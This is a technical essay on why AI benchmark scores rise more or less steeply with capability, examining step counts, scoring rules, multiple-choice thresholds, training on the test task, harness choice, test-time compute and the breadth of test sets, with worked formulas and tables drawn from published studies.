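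The scoring rule therefore can't explain the largest differences between benchmarks. ARC-AGI is 2.6 times as steep as WeirdML. Even if ARC-AGI had only long, all-or-nothing items and WeirdML gave credit for every step, the scoring rule would make ARC-AGI at most 1.4 times as steep (4.39/3.08).

The 30% limit depends on assuming a logistic curve, though. If each step followed a cumulative normal curve, ten steps would shorten the rise by 42% and a hundred by 58%, with no lower limit on its length. The two curves differ mainly near 0% and 100%. Success on a hundred-step task depends on whether each step succeeds 98% or 99.9% of the time, and a small test can't distinguish the curves in that range.

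Research on training compute gives some support to the logistic version. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token, a measure of how badly the model predicts each piece of the answer, falls as a power of model size. The same form in training compute F gives

score = exp(−n (F/F₀)^(−a))

where F₀ is a constant and a sets how fast the loss falls. Setting the score to q and taking logarithms gives

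ln F = ln F₀ + (ln n − ln(−ln q)) / a

The term with n is again the same at 10% and 90%, so it cancels:

10–90 rise = 3.08 / a in natural-log units, or 1.34 / a orders of magnitude

Here the number of steps has no effect on how steeply the score rises. A task with ten times as many steps has the same curve, shifted to the right.

In this version, the steepness depends on the exponent a, which has to differ between benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues use an exponent of 0.155 for the general loss on text, after subtracting the part that no model can remove. If the loss on benchmark answers fell at that pace, every rise would span 8.6 orders of magnitude of compute. The rise on GSM8K, as estimated from the two Llama 2 models, spans only 1.8, which requires an exponent of about 0.74. Errors on school arithmetic would therefore have to fall much faster with compute than errors in predicting text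 generally.

### Why long tasks still look steeper

If step count barely changes how steeply scores rise, something else must explain the abrupt curves in the arithmetic experiments. Part of the explanation is that researchers test only a limited range of models, and they see a different stretch of the curve on each task. The table shows results from the compute formula for four models, with a = 0.5 and F₀ set so that the smallest model completes a single step 37% of the time.

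| Compute, relative to the smallest model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 4% | 0% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 4% |

All three columns follow the same curve, with a rise of 2.7 orders of magnitude. Scores on the one-step task seem to improve gradually because even the smallest model is already partway up the curve. On the ten-step task, the same models seem to acquire an ability from nothing. Scoring by edit distance also makes progress look gradual, because it gives credit for individual correct digits and so moves the tested models onto the upper part of the curve.

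The shape of the curve adds to this impression. With many steps, the climb from 10% to 50% takes 1.20 units of x and the climb from 50% to 90% takes 1.88, compared with 2.20 for each on the logistic curve. If the best model tested is still near 50%, a researcher sees only the first climb, which is 45% shorter than on the logistic curve.

Small tests and gaps between model sizes make the climb look even more sudden. A model with a true accuracy of 0.005% will almost certainly score zero on 1,000 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues tested no version of GPT-3 between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap that could hide most of a climb.

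Berti and colleagues cite a case from earlier work by Ganguli and others, in which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. The apparent leap at the end spans a 13-fold increase in model size. The negative logarithms of the scores, 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22, fall as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.8 between the first two models and 0.9 between the last two. One smooth curve that rises over about 1.5 orders of magnitude in parameters fits all three scores reasonably well, though three points can't establish it.

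Such curves look smoother when more models are tested, as expected. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) placed 77 models from 21 families on a shared capability scale. Several abilities that were reputed to emerge suddenly followed a smooth S-curve, which the researchers could predict from models weaker than Llama 2 7B. Smooth curves can still be steep, so this result is stronger evidence that the gains are predictable than that they are gradual.

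### Short and long tasks in one benchmark

Long tasks have slightly steeper score curves, but they are also harder, so mixing them with short tasks widens a benchmark's spread of difficulty. When the number of steps, n, is large, the curve's midpoint is at about x = ln n + 0.37, so every tenfold increase in n moves it up by about 2.3 units.

A benchmark might have equal numbers of one-step, ten-step and hundred-step tasks. At x = −0.85, models complete 30% of the one-step tasks and almost none of the others, so the total score is 10%. The score reaches 90% at x = 5.78, where most failures are on the hundred-step tasks. This rise takes 6.6 units of x, twice as many as for the ten-step tasks alone and 1.5 times as many as for the one-step tasks alone. All-or-nothing scoring makes the benchmark's overall rise much shallower, even though it makes the rise on each long task slightly steeper.

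A designer who wants a steep curve should therefore keep the tasks about equally long. Making them all longer would mostly delay the climb.

### Partial credit and repeated attempts

Under the logistic model, a rule that awards the share of steps completed correctly gives an average score of p, whatever the number of steps. The rise is then 4.39 again, and the midpoint is again that of a single step. Under the power-law model, partial credit changes only the position, and the rise remains 3.08/a.

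In some tasks a mistake ends the attempt, and the score is the share of steps completed before it. If a task has n steps and the chance of getting each one right is p, the expected score is the average of p, p², p³, up to pⁿ. For ten steps this gives a rise of 3.93, which is between the values for full partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring.

Best-of-k scoring counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. With independent attempts,

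score = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the all-or-nothing formula with success and failure exchanged. So on the logistic curve, ten attempts give the same rise of 3.20 as ten steps, but the midpoint moves 2.63 units to the left instead of the right. If all k attempts must succeed, as a test of reliability might require, the original formula applies with k in place of n.

The result is very different on the power-law curve, where allowing ten attempts at a one-step task shortens the rise to about a third of its length, from 3.08/a to 1.06/a. Weak models on a logistic curve keep a small chance of success, which ten attempts multiply by nearly ten, but on the power-law curve that chance vanishes so quickly that extra attempts help weak models much less than middling ones. Best-of-k could steepen a curve far more than exact match does, but only if success rates fall that fast near zero and the attempts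 are independent, since extra attempts don't help a model that makes the same mistake every time.

### Multiple-choice scoring

A multiple-choice item can switch from wrong to right even more abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a benchmark converts a continuous score into a pass or a fail at a threshold, so smooth progress looks like a sudden jump. On a multiple-choice item, the model passes when it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. If its lead over the strongest wrong option grew steadily with capability, the item would switch from wrong to right at a single level of capability.

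The 30% limit doesn't apply to such a threshold, but the difficulty spread remains even when item width is zero. With a spread of 12 ECI points, reducing item width from 5 to zero shortens the benchmark's rise only from 33 points to 31. With a spread of 5, the same reduction shortens it from 18 points to 13.

In practice, the lead over the wrong options does not grow steadily. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed the calculation of accuracy stage by stage for five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write. It then compares this probability with those of the other listed options only, and finally checks whether the correct option has the highest probability.

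Each scoring step weakened the correlation with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the initial log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Comparing it with the other options reduced that share to 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. If it gives the correct option 40%, it gets the question right when the other three options have 20% each, and wrong when one of them has the whole 60%. As models grow, probability also moves between the wrong options, and this movement does not average out over many questions.

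The 2024 paper measures predictability and does not report slopes, but its mechanism suggests an effect on them. If the lead grows by 0.2 per ECI point and varies between equally capable models with a standard deviation of 1, the item width is 1/0.2, or 5 ECI points. For a given pattern of wrong answers, the threshold makes an item switch abruptly from wrong to right as capability rises, but differences in that pattern between models spread the switch over a range of capability. Multiple-choice scoring could therefore make a benchmark either steeper or shallower than one with written answers.

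The answer format also affects when scores start to rise. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu et al., 2024) compares two ways of posing the same questions. One ranks the full text of each answer by the probability the model assigns to it, and this shows progress even in very small models. The other lists the options and asks for a letter, which models cannot do until they have several billion parameters. Scores in the second format can stay flat while models' knowledge of the subject improves, then rise quickly once models learn to answer by letter.

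### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. Berti and colleagues list four tasks on which scores rose abruptly even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. They also describe an experiment by Du and colleagues (2024), who trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and scored them on two broad exam benchmarks, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Scores still jumped when measured by the probability of the correct choice or by the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the probabilities. Both measures also depend on the wrong options, which makes this evidence less decisive.

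In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues avoid this problem and explain the jumps differently. They trained 200 small models at each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned a general method and one of models that had not.

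As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs grew gradually. Successful and failed runs still formed separate clusters when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. The scoring rule therefore did not create the gap between success and failure in this experiment.

A similar pattern appeared on MMLU when researchers reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies stayed near 0% while others scored 25% or more, and the loss also formed distinct clusters. However, the gap mostly separates copies that had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer from those that had not, so it is weak evidence that knowledge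 of the exam subjects arrives in jumps.

Across large populations of models, the jumps seem to disappear. Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with model size on any of the twelve. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results, because the average across training runs rises smoothly if different runs acquire a skill at different sizes. Part of an item's width would then come from luck in training. A benchmark curve that combines many developers' models includes that luck, so it can be shallower than the curve for any single series of models.

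## The view that progress is faster on some skills than on others

Scores on a benchmark can also rise quickly because models improved unusually fast at the skill it tests. If developers find a training method that suits mathematics, scores on mathematics benchmarks will rise faster than scores on other benchmarks, whether the problems are similar or varied.

The logistic formula has no place for this, because it gives each model a single capability, C. Adding a term S for the model's extra ability in the benchmark's own skill gives

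score = σ(α(C + S − D))

If S is the same for every model, it only shifts the curve sideways. If S instead grows by g points for each ECI point of general capability, a fit of scores against the ECI has a slope of α(1 + g), and the 10–90 rise shrinks from 4.39/α to 4.39/(α(1 + g)). With g = 0.5, a rise that would otherwise take 30 ECI points takes 20. The fit gives only the product α(1 + g), not α and g separately, so a benchmark with very uniform items can have the same curve as one in a field where progress is fast.

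Comparing two models on many benchmarks gives some idea of how uneven progress is. If the models differed only in capability (C), the gain in log-odds on each benchmark would be that benchmark's slope times the difference in C. Slopes measured on the ECI differ by a factor of about three, so the gains should too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists scores for both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column is calculated from these scores.

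| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering of software) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.8 |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 0.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.1 |

The largest gain is about seven times the gain on GPQA Diamond and an even larger multiple of the gain on DeepSWE. Faulty questions may be limiting high scores on GPQA Diamond, and random error affects the small gains most. OpenAI also chose which benchmarks to publish. Even so, differences in slope alone are unlikely to produce such a wide range of gains.

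Most of the variation between models is still shared across skills. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But rank correlations are weak evidence of how fast scores rise, because two benchmarks could rank every model in the same order while scores rose twice as fast on one as on the other.

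### Training on the test task

A model can get better at a particular kind of task by training on similar examples. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this from training on the test data, where a benchmark's own questions end up in the training set. To train on the task, developers might add question-and-answer exercises to the training text, or choose a data mixture because it gives higher benchmark scores. Technical reports for several model families have mentioned such practices since late 2023. The paper treats them as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

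They tested 56 base models, which had not yet had chat training, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GSM8K and the multiple-choice test MMLU. To compare older and newer models at equal training compute, they fitted

A = a · max(0, log F − c) + θN + r

Accuracy stays around the score from guessing until training compute passes a threshold, then rises. With the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored more than 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K.

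The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it further) on the same data. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 examples from two public mathematics datasets for GSM8K. After three passes through the data, the newer models no longer had a significant advantage on either benchmark. The older models had improved much more, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

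Newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have come from the question format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which are normally scored by the probability a model assigns to the full text of each answer. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. When they scored MMLU by the probability of each answer's text, the lead disappeared. Newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more, and memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation for the lead.

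The evidence for GSM8K is weaker because it includes no such change of format. Training an older model on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples could teach it real skills that newer models already had. The equal scores afterwards show that the gap took little compute to close, but the newer models may still have been better at mathematics before that training.

Practice also changed when abilities appeared to emerge. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed near the guessing level until training compute reached about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 17 times less. A linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. Much of the sudden climb had occurred because small models were unfamiliar with the task. Switching to the Brier score had not removed the jump.

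Practice can therefore make scores rise more gradually with compute but faster over time. If developers adopt it while scores on a benchmark are climbing, scores rise even at constant compute. Near the middle of the curve, a 19-point gain on GSM8K equals 0.77 in log-odds, or about 18% of the log-odds distance between scores of 10% and 90%. The 7-point gain on MMLU, corrected for guessing, covers about 8% of that distance. These effects are too small to explain the fourfold differences in calendar time between recent benchmarks, although they are averages and some models gained much more.

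Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a much larger effect in mathematics. Their method first uses reinforcement learning to train the model on a single question with a known answer. It then trains the model on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding each attempt that matches the model's most common answer to that question.

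In published results, fine-tuned versions of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the original. The gap almost vanished once all the models, including the original, had been trained on practice questions. Overfitting to those questions does not fully explain the gain, since models trained on half of the MATH500 benchmark did about as well on the other half.

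Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are actually gains in familiarity with the task. That conclusion may be too strong. Reinforcement learning on mathematics questions closely resembles the training that produced several of the fine-tuned models, so it could be teaching the original model to reason as well as to recognise the task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the output of a stronger model, also kept its lead after this reinforcement learning.

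### Benchmarks that laboratories report

If developers trained specifically for the benchmarks they advertise, models should look more capable on those than on others. Ho and colleagues tested this by treating a benchmark as "optimised for" if any of eight leading AI developers had publicly reported a score on it. They compared nine reported benchmarks with ten unreported ones, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult.

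Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported group. That is about 3 ECI points, or two months of progress at the pace since April 2024. To see whether chance could produce such a difference, the researchers repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random. These random divisions often gave a difference at least as large. The p-value averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on the benchmark used to set the scale.

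The result is not statistically significant, but the effect could still exist. A p-value of 0.22 implies that the random differences have a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test is two-sided or one-sided. A rough 95% interval for the true advantage would reach up to 0.3 or 0.4 units, or 7–10 ECI points. An advantage worth a full year of progress is therefore unlikely, but one worth half a year remains possible.

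The effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found could therefore easily go undetected here. On GSM8K's fitted curve, a gain of 0.77 in log-odds corresponds to about 6 ECI points, or 0.24 units.

The comparison also doesn't capture training that helps on both groups of benchmarks. A model trained on multiple-choice questions will do better on unreported multiple-choice benchmarks too. The groups also differ in subject, since the reported group includes two mathematics benchmarks, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, while WeirdML is in the unreported group. Faster progress in mathematics could raise scores in the reported group even if no developer had trained for a particular benchmark.

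### New methods in mathematics

Training reasoning models, a new method, is more likely to have had an effect of its own in mathematics than in any other field. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the score on OTIS Mock AIME rose by 3.6 in log-odds. The benchmark's fitted curve predicts a gain of only about 2.7 for models that are about 11 ECI points apart, as these two are.

Part of the excess may come from the choice of models. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a second pattern in benchmark scores alongside general capability. This pattern, which the analyst called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak mathematics and vision and is common among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores below the fitted curve on OTIS Mock AIME, so a comparison that starts with it makes progress in mathematics look faster.

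Larger samples of open models also point to faster progress in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues tested 2,400 additional models released up to March 2026. The score limits they had fitted to earlier models held on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were on MATH Level 5, where the best attainable scores rose mostly among models with the most training compute.

A steep curve could produce large gains on MATH Level 5 without any extra progress in mathematics. We can check this using the model of size and release date that Zhang and colleagues fitted. If a single general capability grew with both size and date, the ratio of the log-odds gain on MATH Level 5 to the gain on MMLU-Pro would be the same for both. For size, the ratio is 1.6 in the latest data. Over time, at a constant 13 billion parameters, it is 2.3 if MMLU-Pro is corrected for guessing and 3.4 if it isn't.

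By this estimate, mathematics scores rose about 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast as expected from the difference in steepness. The estimate is rough because size had a much weaker effect on both benchmarks in the earliest data. But it suggests that the faster rise came partly from steepness and partly from progress specific to mathematics.

Another possible explanation is that test questions leaked into training data. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, with their scores on MATH-500. All the models came out after MATH-500, but only some came out after the AIME questions were public. If the AIME questions had leaked, the later models should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, they did slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15), so a modest effect remains possible.

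### FrontierMath Tier 4

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, far above the score of about 75% that an earlier forecast implied for its ECI of 167. The forecast, a logistic fit published in spring 2026, put a score of 50% at an ECI of 161.6 and a score of 95% at 176 ± 4.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI has made two of the 43 problems public, and a score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of the other 41. The curve predicted about 31. If the model had an independent 75% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation would be about three problems, so its score was more than three standard deviations above the expected one.

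Claude Fable 5 also beat the forecast, so this may not be a sudden advance in mathematics. The forecast for its ECI of 162.5 was about 55%, but it scores 87.8% in OpenAI's table. An error in the slope alone can't explain both results, so the midpoint of 161.6 must also have been too high. With that midpoint, the curve would have to rise from 10% to 90% within about 2 ECI points to match Fable 5's score.

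The change of problem set would explain why. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Subtracting the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 leaves about 19 faulty problems among the original 50 in Tier 4. Scores on the old set could then have reached at most about 62%, and a raw score of 50% would have meant solving about 81% of the problems without errors. A curve fitted in spring 2026 would have used the old set and, without a correction for this ceiling, would have had too high a midpoint and too shallow a slope.

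An earlier correction shows how such errors can hide what strong models can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation found it had graded one problem incorrectly. Five runs of GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 models had solved the problem without getting credit. Another problem was misstated, and two GPT-5.2 models solved it after Epoch AI fixed the wording.

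Two points are enough to draw a rough curve for the corrected set. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or 8% after correcting for the ceiling. The best models at the time had an ECI of about 147, judging by Ho and colleagues' capability estimates. A logistic curve through that point and Astra's score has a rise of about 14 ECI points. It predicts a score of 91% for Fable 5, about one problem more than the model solved.

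The three scores therefore fit one smooth curve, with no jump for Astra. One more mistake by Astra would lengthen the rise to 16 points, still shorter than the roughly 21 points in the spring forecast. Most of the surprise seems to have come from fitting a curve to a flawed problem set.

But steady, faster progress in mathematics would also produce a smooth curve. If mathematical ability had grown by 1.5 points for every ECI point since July 2025, it would have risen 21 points while the ECI rose 14. Tier 4 scores and the ECI aren't enough to determine how much of the steepness comes from the problems and how much from the pace of progress. The ECI also includes mathematics benchmarks, so any lead in mathematics would raise the index too and look smaller than it is.

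### More computation per answer

A model can improve its score by spending longer on each question, with no change in its training. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis gives results for GPT-6 Astra at five levels of effort on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The model's score rises from 43 at the lowest level, where it takes 3.1 minutes per task, to 57 at the highest, where it takes 19.2 minutes. Roughly doubling the time from 3.1 to 6.6 minutes adds 9 points, while roughly doubling it from 9.4 to 19.2 minutes adds only 2.

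If developers allow more computation with each release, some of the rise in scores comes from the extra computation. This was a problem with early FrontierMath results. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Elliot Glazer, first author of the FrontierMath paper, wrote that OpenAI's results used far more reasoning time than users could get. Any gap between those results and a public model's score would therefore have reflected a difference in computation as well as in models.

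Epoch AI often lists a model's reasoning settings as separate entries, so the ECI can account for the general benefit of extra effort. This works only if every score for an entry comes from the same setting, but OpenAI reports each model's maximum score at any level of effort, so the settings may differ between benchmarks. Even with one setting, extra time may help more on long mathematics problems than on factual questions, and the ECI would not remove that difference.

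### Better harnesses

On ARC-AGI-3, the score depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The model and the test items were the same, so neither the spread of difficulty nor a gain in training can explain the difference. OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to match real use better and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

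The choice of harness greatly affects how steep the measured rise is. The estimate of four to five months to go from 10% to 90% is based on the lower score, and using the higher score would shorten it to about two months. Log-odds exaggerate differences near 100%, but even if the higher score were counted as only 95%, the rise would take about three months.

Mixing harnesses can also exaggerate the gap between models. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, and its note about the harness mentions only Astra. If Sol ran on the Standard harness, Astra's lead on that harness is about 55 percentage points, and the other 37 come from the change of harness.

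If the early and late scores on a benchmark were obtained with different harnesses (the software around the model), the steepness of the rise reflects progress in the whole system, and the model's share of that progress is unknown. A better harness can still be a real improvement for users, who get the model and the software together.

### General acceleration and the choice of axis

When AI progress speeds up generally, every benchmark goes from low to high scores in less time, even if no skill improves faster than the others. The near-doubling of pace that Ho and colleagues date to April 2024 would nearly halve the time a benchmark takes to do this, but a model of a given capability would still get the same score.

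The estimated speedup is a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of 2 that the researchers had set as their threshold for an acceleration. Adding sparser data from before 2023 lowers the estimate to about 1.7. METR's time horizons also suggest faster progress, since their doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024. If the estimated date of the break is right, it came several months before the first reasoning models, so they can't be its only cause. A method that fits just one break may also misdate a change that happened in stages.

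The table shows which axes remove a general acceleration and which remove the other effects.

| Effect | Calendar time | Training compute, one recipe | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General acceleration | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| New method that mainly helps one skill | Remains | Removed if all sizes use it | Mostly remains |
| Training on the test task | Remains | Removed if all sizes get the same practice | Remains, except for gains shared across benchmarks |
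| More computation per answer | Remains | Removed if the setting is fixed | General benefit removed if the setting is fixed |
| Better harness | Remains | Removed if the harness is fixed | Remains unless the harness is fixed |

Comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in training compute removes the most skill-specific progress, but small and large models can still respond differently to the same method or practice. This comparison also covers few models, and developers rarely publish a whole family at the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers many more models but leaves most of the skill-specific progress in place.

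Removing that progress requires an axis that measures the skill itself. For a mathematics benchmark, the axis could be a capability estimate based only on other mathematics benchmarks. That estimate would include the extra ability S, so the fitted slope would be close to α again.

Comparing benchmarks within mathematics is a rough substitute. Going from low to high scores takes about 14 ECI points on FrontierMath Tier 4, 17–19 on OTIS Mock AIME and 22–25 on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. Steady extra progress across all of mathematics would shorten these rises by the same proportion, so it can't explain why they differ from each other. It could still explain why all three are much shorter than the 55-point rise on WeirdML.

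## Whether narrow test sets rise faster: evidence from sub-tasks and single questions

Whole-benchmark scores can't show whether mathematics benchmarks climb quickly because their problems are alike or because models have improved unusually fast at mathematics. Results for sub-tasks and single items are more useful because researchers can use them to estimate difficulty spread and item width separately.

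### Whether the parts are steeper than the whole

When scores are plotted against capability, the parts of a benchmark must on average be at least as steep as the whole, because differences between their midpoints widen the combined curve. Suppose a benchmark has two equal parts, each with a 10–90 rise of 20 ECI points. If their midpoints are 10 points apart, the whole benchmark's rise is 24 points, and if they are 30 points apart, it is 43. It is an open question how far apart the midpoints are in real benchmarks.

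The best-known evidence on whether narrow test sets rise faster is indirect and comes from errors in predicting scores. When David Owen of Epoch AI predicted BIG-Bench Hard scores across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points. In the 2024 version of his paper, he reports an average error of 18 points for single BIG-Bench tasks.

Steeper curves on single tasks would produce this pattern. The score on BIG-Bench Hard rises over about four orders of magnitude of compute, so it climbs about 27 points per order near the midpoint. Placing that curve 0.22 orders too far to the left or right gives an error of 6 points. The same misplacement would give an error of 18 points on a task whose score rose over only 1.3 orders.

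But noisy or irregular tasks would also make single-task scores harder to predict than the combined score. BIG-Bench Hard combines 23 tasks. If each task's forecast missed by 18 points on average, and the misses were independent, the forecast for the combined score would miss by only 18/√23, or about 4 points. The actual error was larger than that, so averaging alone is enough to explain why the combined score is easier to predict. So the single-task curves could be just as shallow as the combined one.

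The errors also varied widely between tasks. Epoch AI reports that more than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, while some, especially multiple-choice tasks, had much larger ones. If the 18-point average covers the same forecasts, those for the remaining tasks must have missed by more than 26 points on average. The large average error therefore seems to come more from a group of hard-to-predict tasks than from a general tendency for sub-task scores to rise steeply.

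### Gradual and sudden tasks

The creators of BIG-Bench proposed two measures of how a task's score improves with model size, which Zhao and colleagues write out. Both start by putting the models in order of size and taking the step in score from each model to the next:

linearity = R / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = R / √(median of the squared steps)

R is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and it is negative if the lowest score came from a larger model than the highest. If five models score 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, both measures equal 4. If they score 10%, 11%, 13%, 88% and 90%, linearity falls to 2.1, while breakthroughness rises to 40 because the one large step has little effect on the median.

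Neither measure shows how steeply scores rise, because the formulas use the order of the models but not how much they differ in size. The second set of scores gives a breakthroughness of 40 whether each model is twice or ten times the size of the one before. The result also depends on which models are tested. Adding three models in the gap, with scores of 30%, 50% and 70%, would cut breakthroughness from 40 to less than 5 on the same task.

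*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tracked language models' performance on 74 BIG-Bench tasks during training and compared 12 tasks that improved gradually with 6 that improved suddenly. On the sudden tasks, accuracy climbed steeply once the models' perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly they predict it, fell below 8. In the 30-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models, the gap in perplexity between right and wrong answers began to widen at the same point. A benchmark of these six tasks would therefore have a steep curve. But the researchers chose the tasks for the shape of their curves, so the comparison doesn't show how common such tasks are or whether they are narrower than the others.

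*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) plots scores against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and again the average of five benchmarks is smoother than some of the individual curves. The slope for a single benchmark also depends on the training. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a run that trained on both mathematics and code gained 9.5 points per unit of log compute, 1.7 times the 5.7 points gained by the other run.

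### Differences between subjects

Score curves for individual subjects would test the effect of breadth most directly, but most subjects have too few questions. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists large score differences between smaller and larger models on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. On one set of 35 music questions, an 8-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model score 22.9 points apart. On a set of 334 music questions, models of the same two sizes score only 3.3 points apart.

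Chance probably explains most of the first gap. The two models disagree on 14 of the 35 questions, 11 in one direction and 3 in the other. If each disagreement were a coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Some splits like this can be expected in a table that picks out the largest gaps among many subjects and pairs of models. Chance could also easily make a curve of scores on 35 questions look like a breakthrough or a decline.

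*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyzes difficulty by subject in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and fits a curve to each multiple-choice question. Average accuracy varies little between fields, from 13% in engineering to 19% in the humanities and social sciences. But the difficulties of single questions range from −2.06 to 5.67. The typical question has a slope of 1.49 on that scale, which corresponds to an item width of about 1.1, so the difficulties span nearly seven item widths.

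Taken at face value, these figures mean that almost all of the variation in difficulty is within fields. Splitting the benchmark by subject would then produce curves about as shallow as the overall one, and the breadth of Humanity's Last Exam would have little to do with why its scores have risen slowly. The evidence isn't strong, though, because average accuracy over all the questions is 17%, the same as guessing among six options, and guessing hides differences between fields.

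The difficulties are also skewed, with the median question 2.5 units above the easiest and 5.3 below the hardest. The benchmark's screening against existing models should produce a skew in this direction, though the estimates for the easiest and hardest questions are the least reliable.

### Harmony as a gauge of heterogeneity

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony, which describes how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. They don't rely on the benchmark's own subject labels. Instead, they group questions for which a model produces similar probabilities over possible words, and choose between 2 and 20 groups. For group i, with share wᵢ of the questions and accuracy aᵢ, they calculate

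Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

where μ is the overall accuracy and b is a bandwidth. Each group then gets a weight pᵢ proportional to wᵢKᵢ, and Harmony is the entropy of these weights, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is highest when the weights are equal.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied it to 36 models and 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that biology dominated ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. When they removed questions that were too similar to others, accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high Harmony but shifted significantly on those with low Harmony.

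Harmony is unsuitable for testing whether uneven benchmarks have shallower curves, for two reasons. The first is that its bandwidth is proportional to the typical gap between the groups' accuracies (unless that gap is very small). Three equal-sized groups with accuracies of 65%, 70% and 75% therefore have the same Harmony, 0.98, as three with accuracies of 40%, 70% and 100%. The second benchmark has a much larger spread of difficulty, and should have a much shallower curve.

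Harmony also falls when one subject dominates. If four groups have identical accuracy but one contains 70% of the questions, Harmony is only 0.68. That benchmark is narrower than one with four equal groups, so a low Harmony can be a sign of narrowness. The plain variance of the groups' accuracies would be a better measure for this purpose.

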